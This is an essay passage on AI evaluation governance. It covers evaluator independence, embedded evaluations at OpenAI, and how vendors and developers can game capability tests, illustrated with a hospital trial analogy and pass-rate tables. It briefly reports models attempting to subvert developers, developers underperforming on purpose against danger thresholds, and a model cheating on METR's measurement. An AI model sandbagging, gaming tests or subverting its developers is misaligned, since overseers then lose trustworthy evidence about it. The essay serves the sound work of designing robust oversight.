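Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make sure that all this access leads to useful results. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows one difficulty. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the outside researchers spent six days on site and faced so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a person's. More access without more time would have made that problem worse. (Mother Jones's parent company is suing OpenAI.)

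It helps to start from a claim that evidence could refute. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building each assessment around the developer's safety claims. At OpenAI, Apollo is testing four such claims, one of which is that models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use. A single clear attempt would disprove that claim. But the terms that Mowshowitz quotes cover access and publication and don't commit OpenAI to doing anything if a claim proves false. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions. An agreement could fix this by specifying what the developer will do if each claim proves false, such as pausing a training run until someone has explained the attempt.

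Money also affects what evaluators find, and so does the companies' freedom to pick their own assessors. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a post on LessWrong, argues that evaluators are subordinate to developers because they depend on them for model access. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account, which discloses this at the top (METR, 2026). Goodfire, another of OpenAI's new assessors, reportedly turned down a takeover offer from OpenAI worth more than $5 billion. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's work is primarily for OpenAI's own researchers. Such work may make the models safer, but it resembles consultancy more than an audit.

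AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, calls for embedded evaluators to keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. It also calls for several evaluators with different expertise, who should report where they disagree. These conditions are reasonable, but they don't stop a company from replacing an evaluator it finds too critical. A regulator could prevent that by assigning the evaluators itself.

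### When people game the test

Once a result can stop a release, people who want the release have a reason to influence the result, and they can do so without lying. Suppose a vendor runs the 60-letter trial ten times on fresh records and shows the hospital only the best run. A high-error assistant has about a 5% chance of passing any one trial, but a 38% chance of passing at least one of ten.

Whether a company gains by overstating or understating a model's capabilities depends on the rule. The vendor wants its assistant to look capable, while a developer facing a threshold for dangerous capabilities may prefer a model that looks weak, and can get that result by not trying hard to make it succeed. The model may also game the test. METR found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating.

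People can also move the threshold. After one error in 60 letters, someone could get the assistant accepted by arguing that the penalty for a wrong pass should be 350 points instead of 400. Outsiders may struggle to tell such a move from an honest correction. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons on 26 May 2026, saying that the new wording better tracks the threat. The following month, it decided that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic changed the threshold to suit the model, but a threshold that had stood for a year would have been more reassuring.

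The hospital can prevent the ten-trial trick by running the trial itself, once, on records the vendor has never seen. Outsiders can't check withheld records for mistakes, so the hospital should let somebody other than the vendor inspect them. It also needs new cases for every round, because a vendor that learns which letters failed will fix those letters first.

Fixing the threshold in advance makes it much harder to argue afterwards that the cost is lower. Anthropic gave up prespecified tests in 2024 because they might miss new risks or be too cautious, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. These are fair reasons not to freeze the tests, but they don't apply to the threshold for a decision that is already under way. The hospital could let testers add a test at any time but require the director's signature to remove one.

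Independent testers have less reason to want a particular answer, but they help least when they have little access or time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that this is often the case. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

Using several measures for one hazard makes gaming harder, because a trick that works on one may fail on another. But the hospital has to decide beforehand how to combine them. Suppose three independent tests each have the pass rates of the 60-letter trial:

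| Rule | Low-error assistant passes | High-error assistant passes |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 74% | 5% |
| Must pass all three | 41% | 0.01% |
| Must pass at least one | 98% | 13% |

Real tests of the same hazard are rarely independent, so the benefit of adding more is smaller than these figures suggest.

These remedies don't help with hazards missing from the list. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) criticised policy proposals that let companies choose which evaluations to run. The list should therefore be open to people who gain nothing from the sale. A family doctor who has seen patients come home with the wrong dose should be able to add a hazard, and the hospital should have to give a written reason for leaving it untested.
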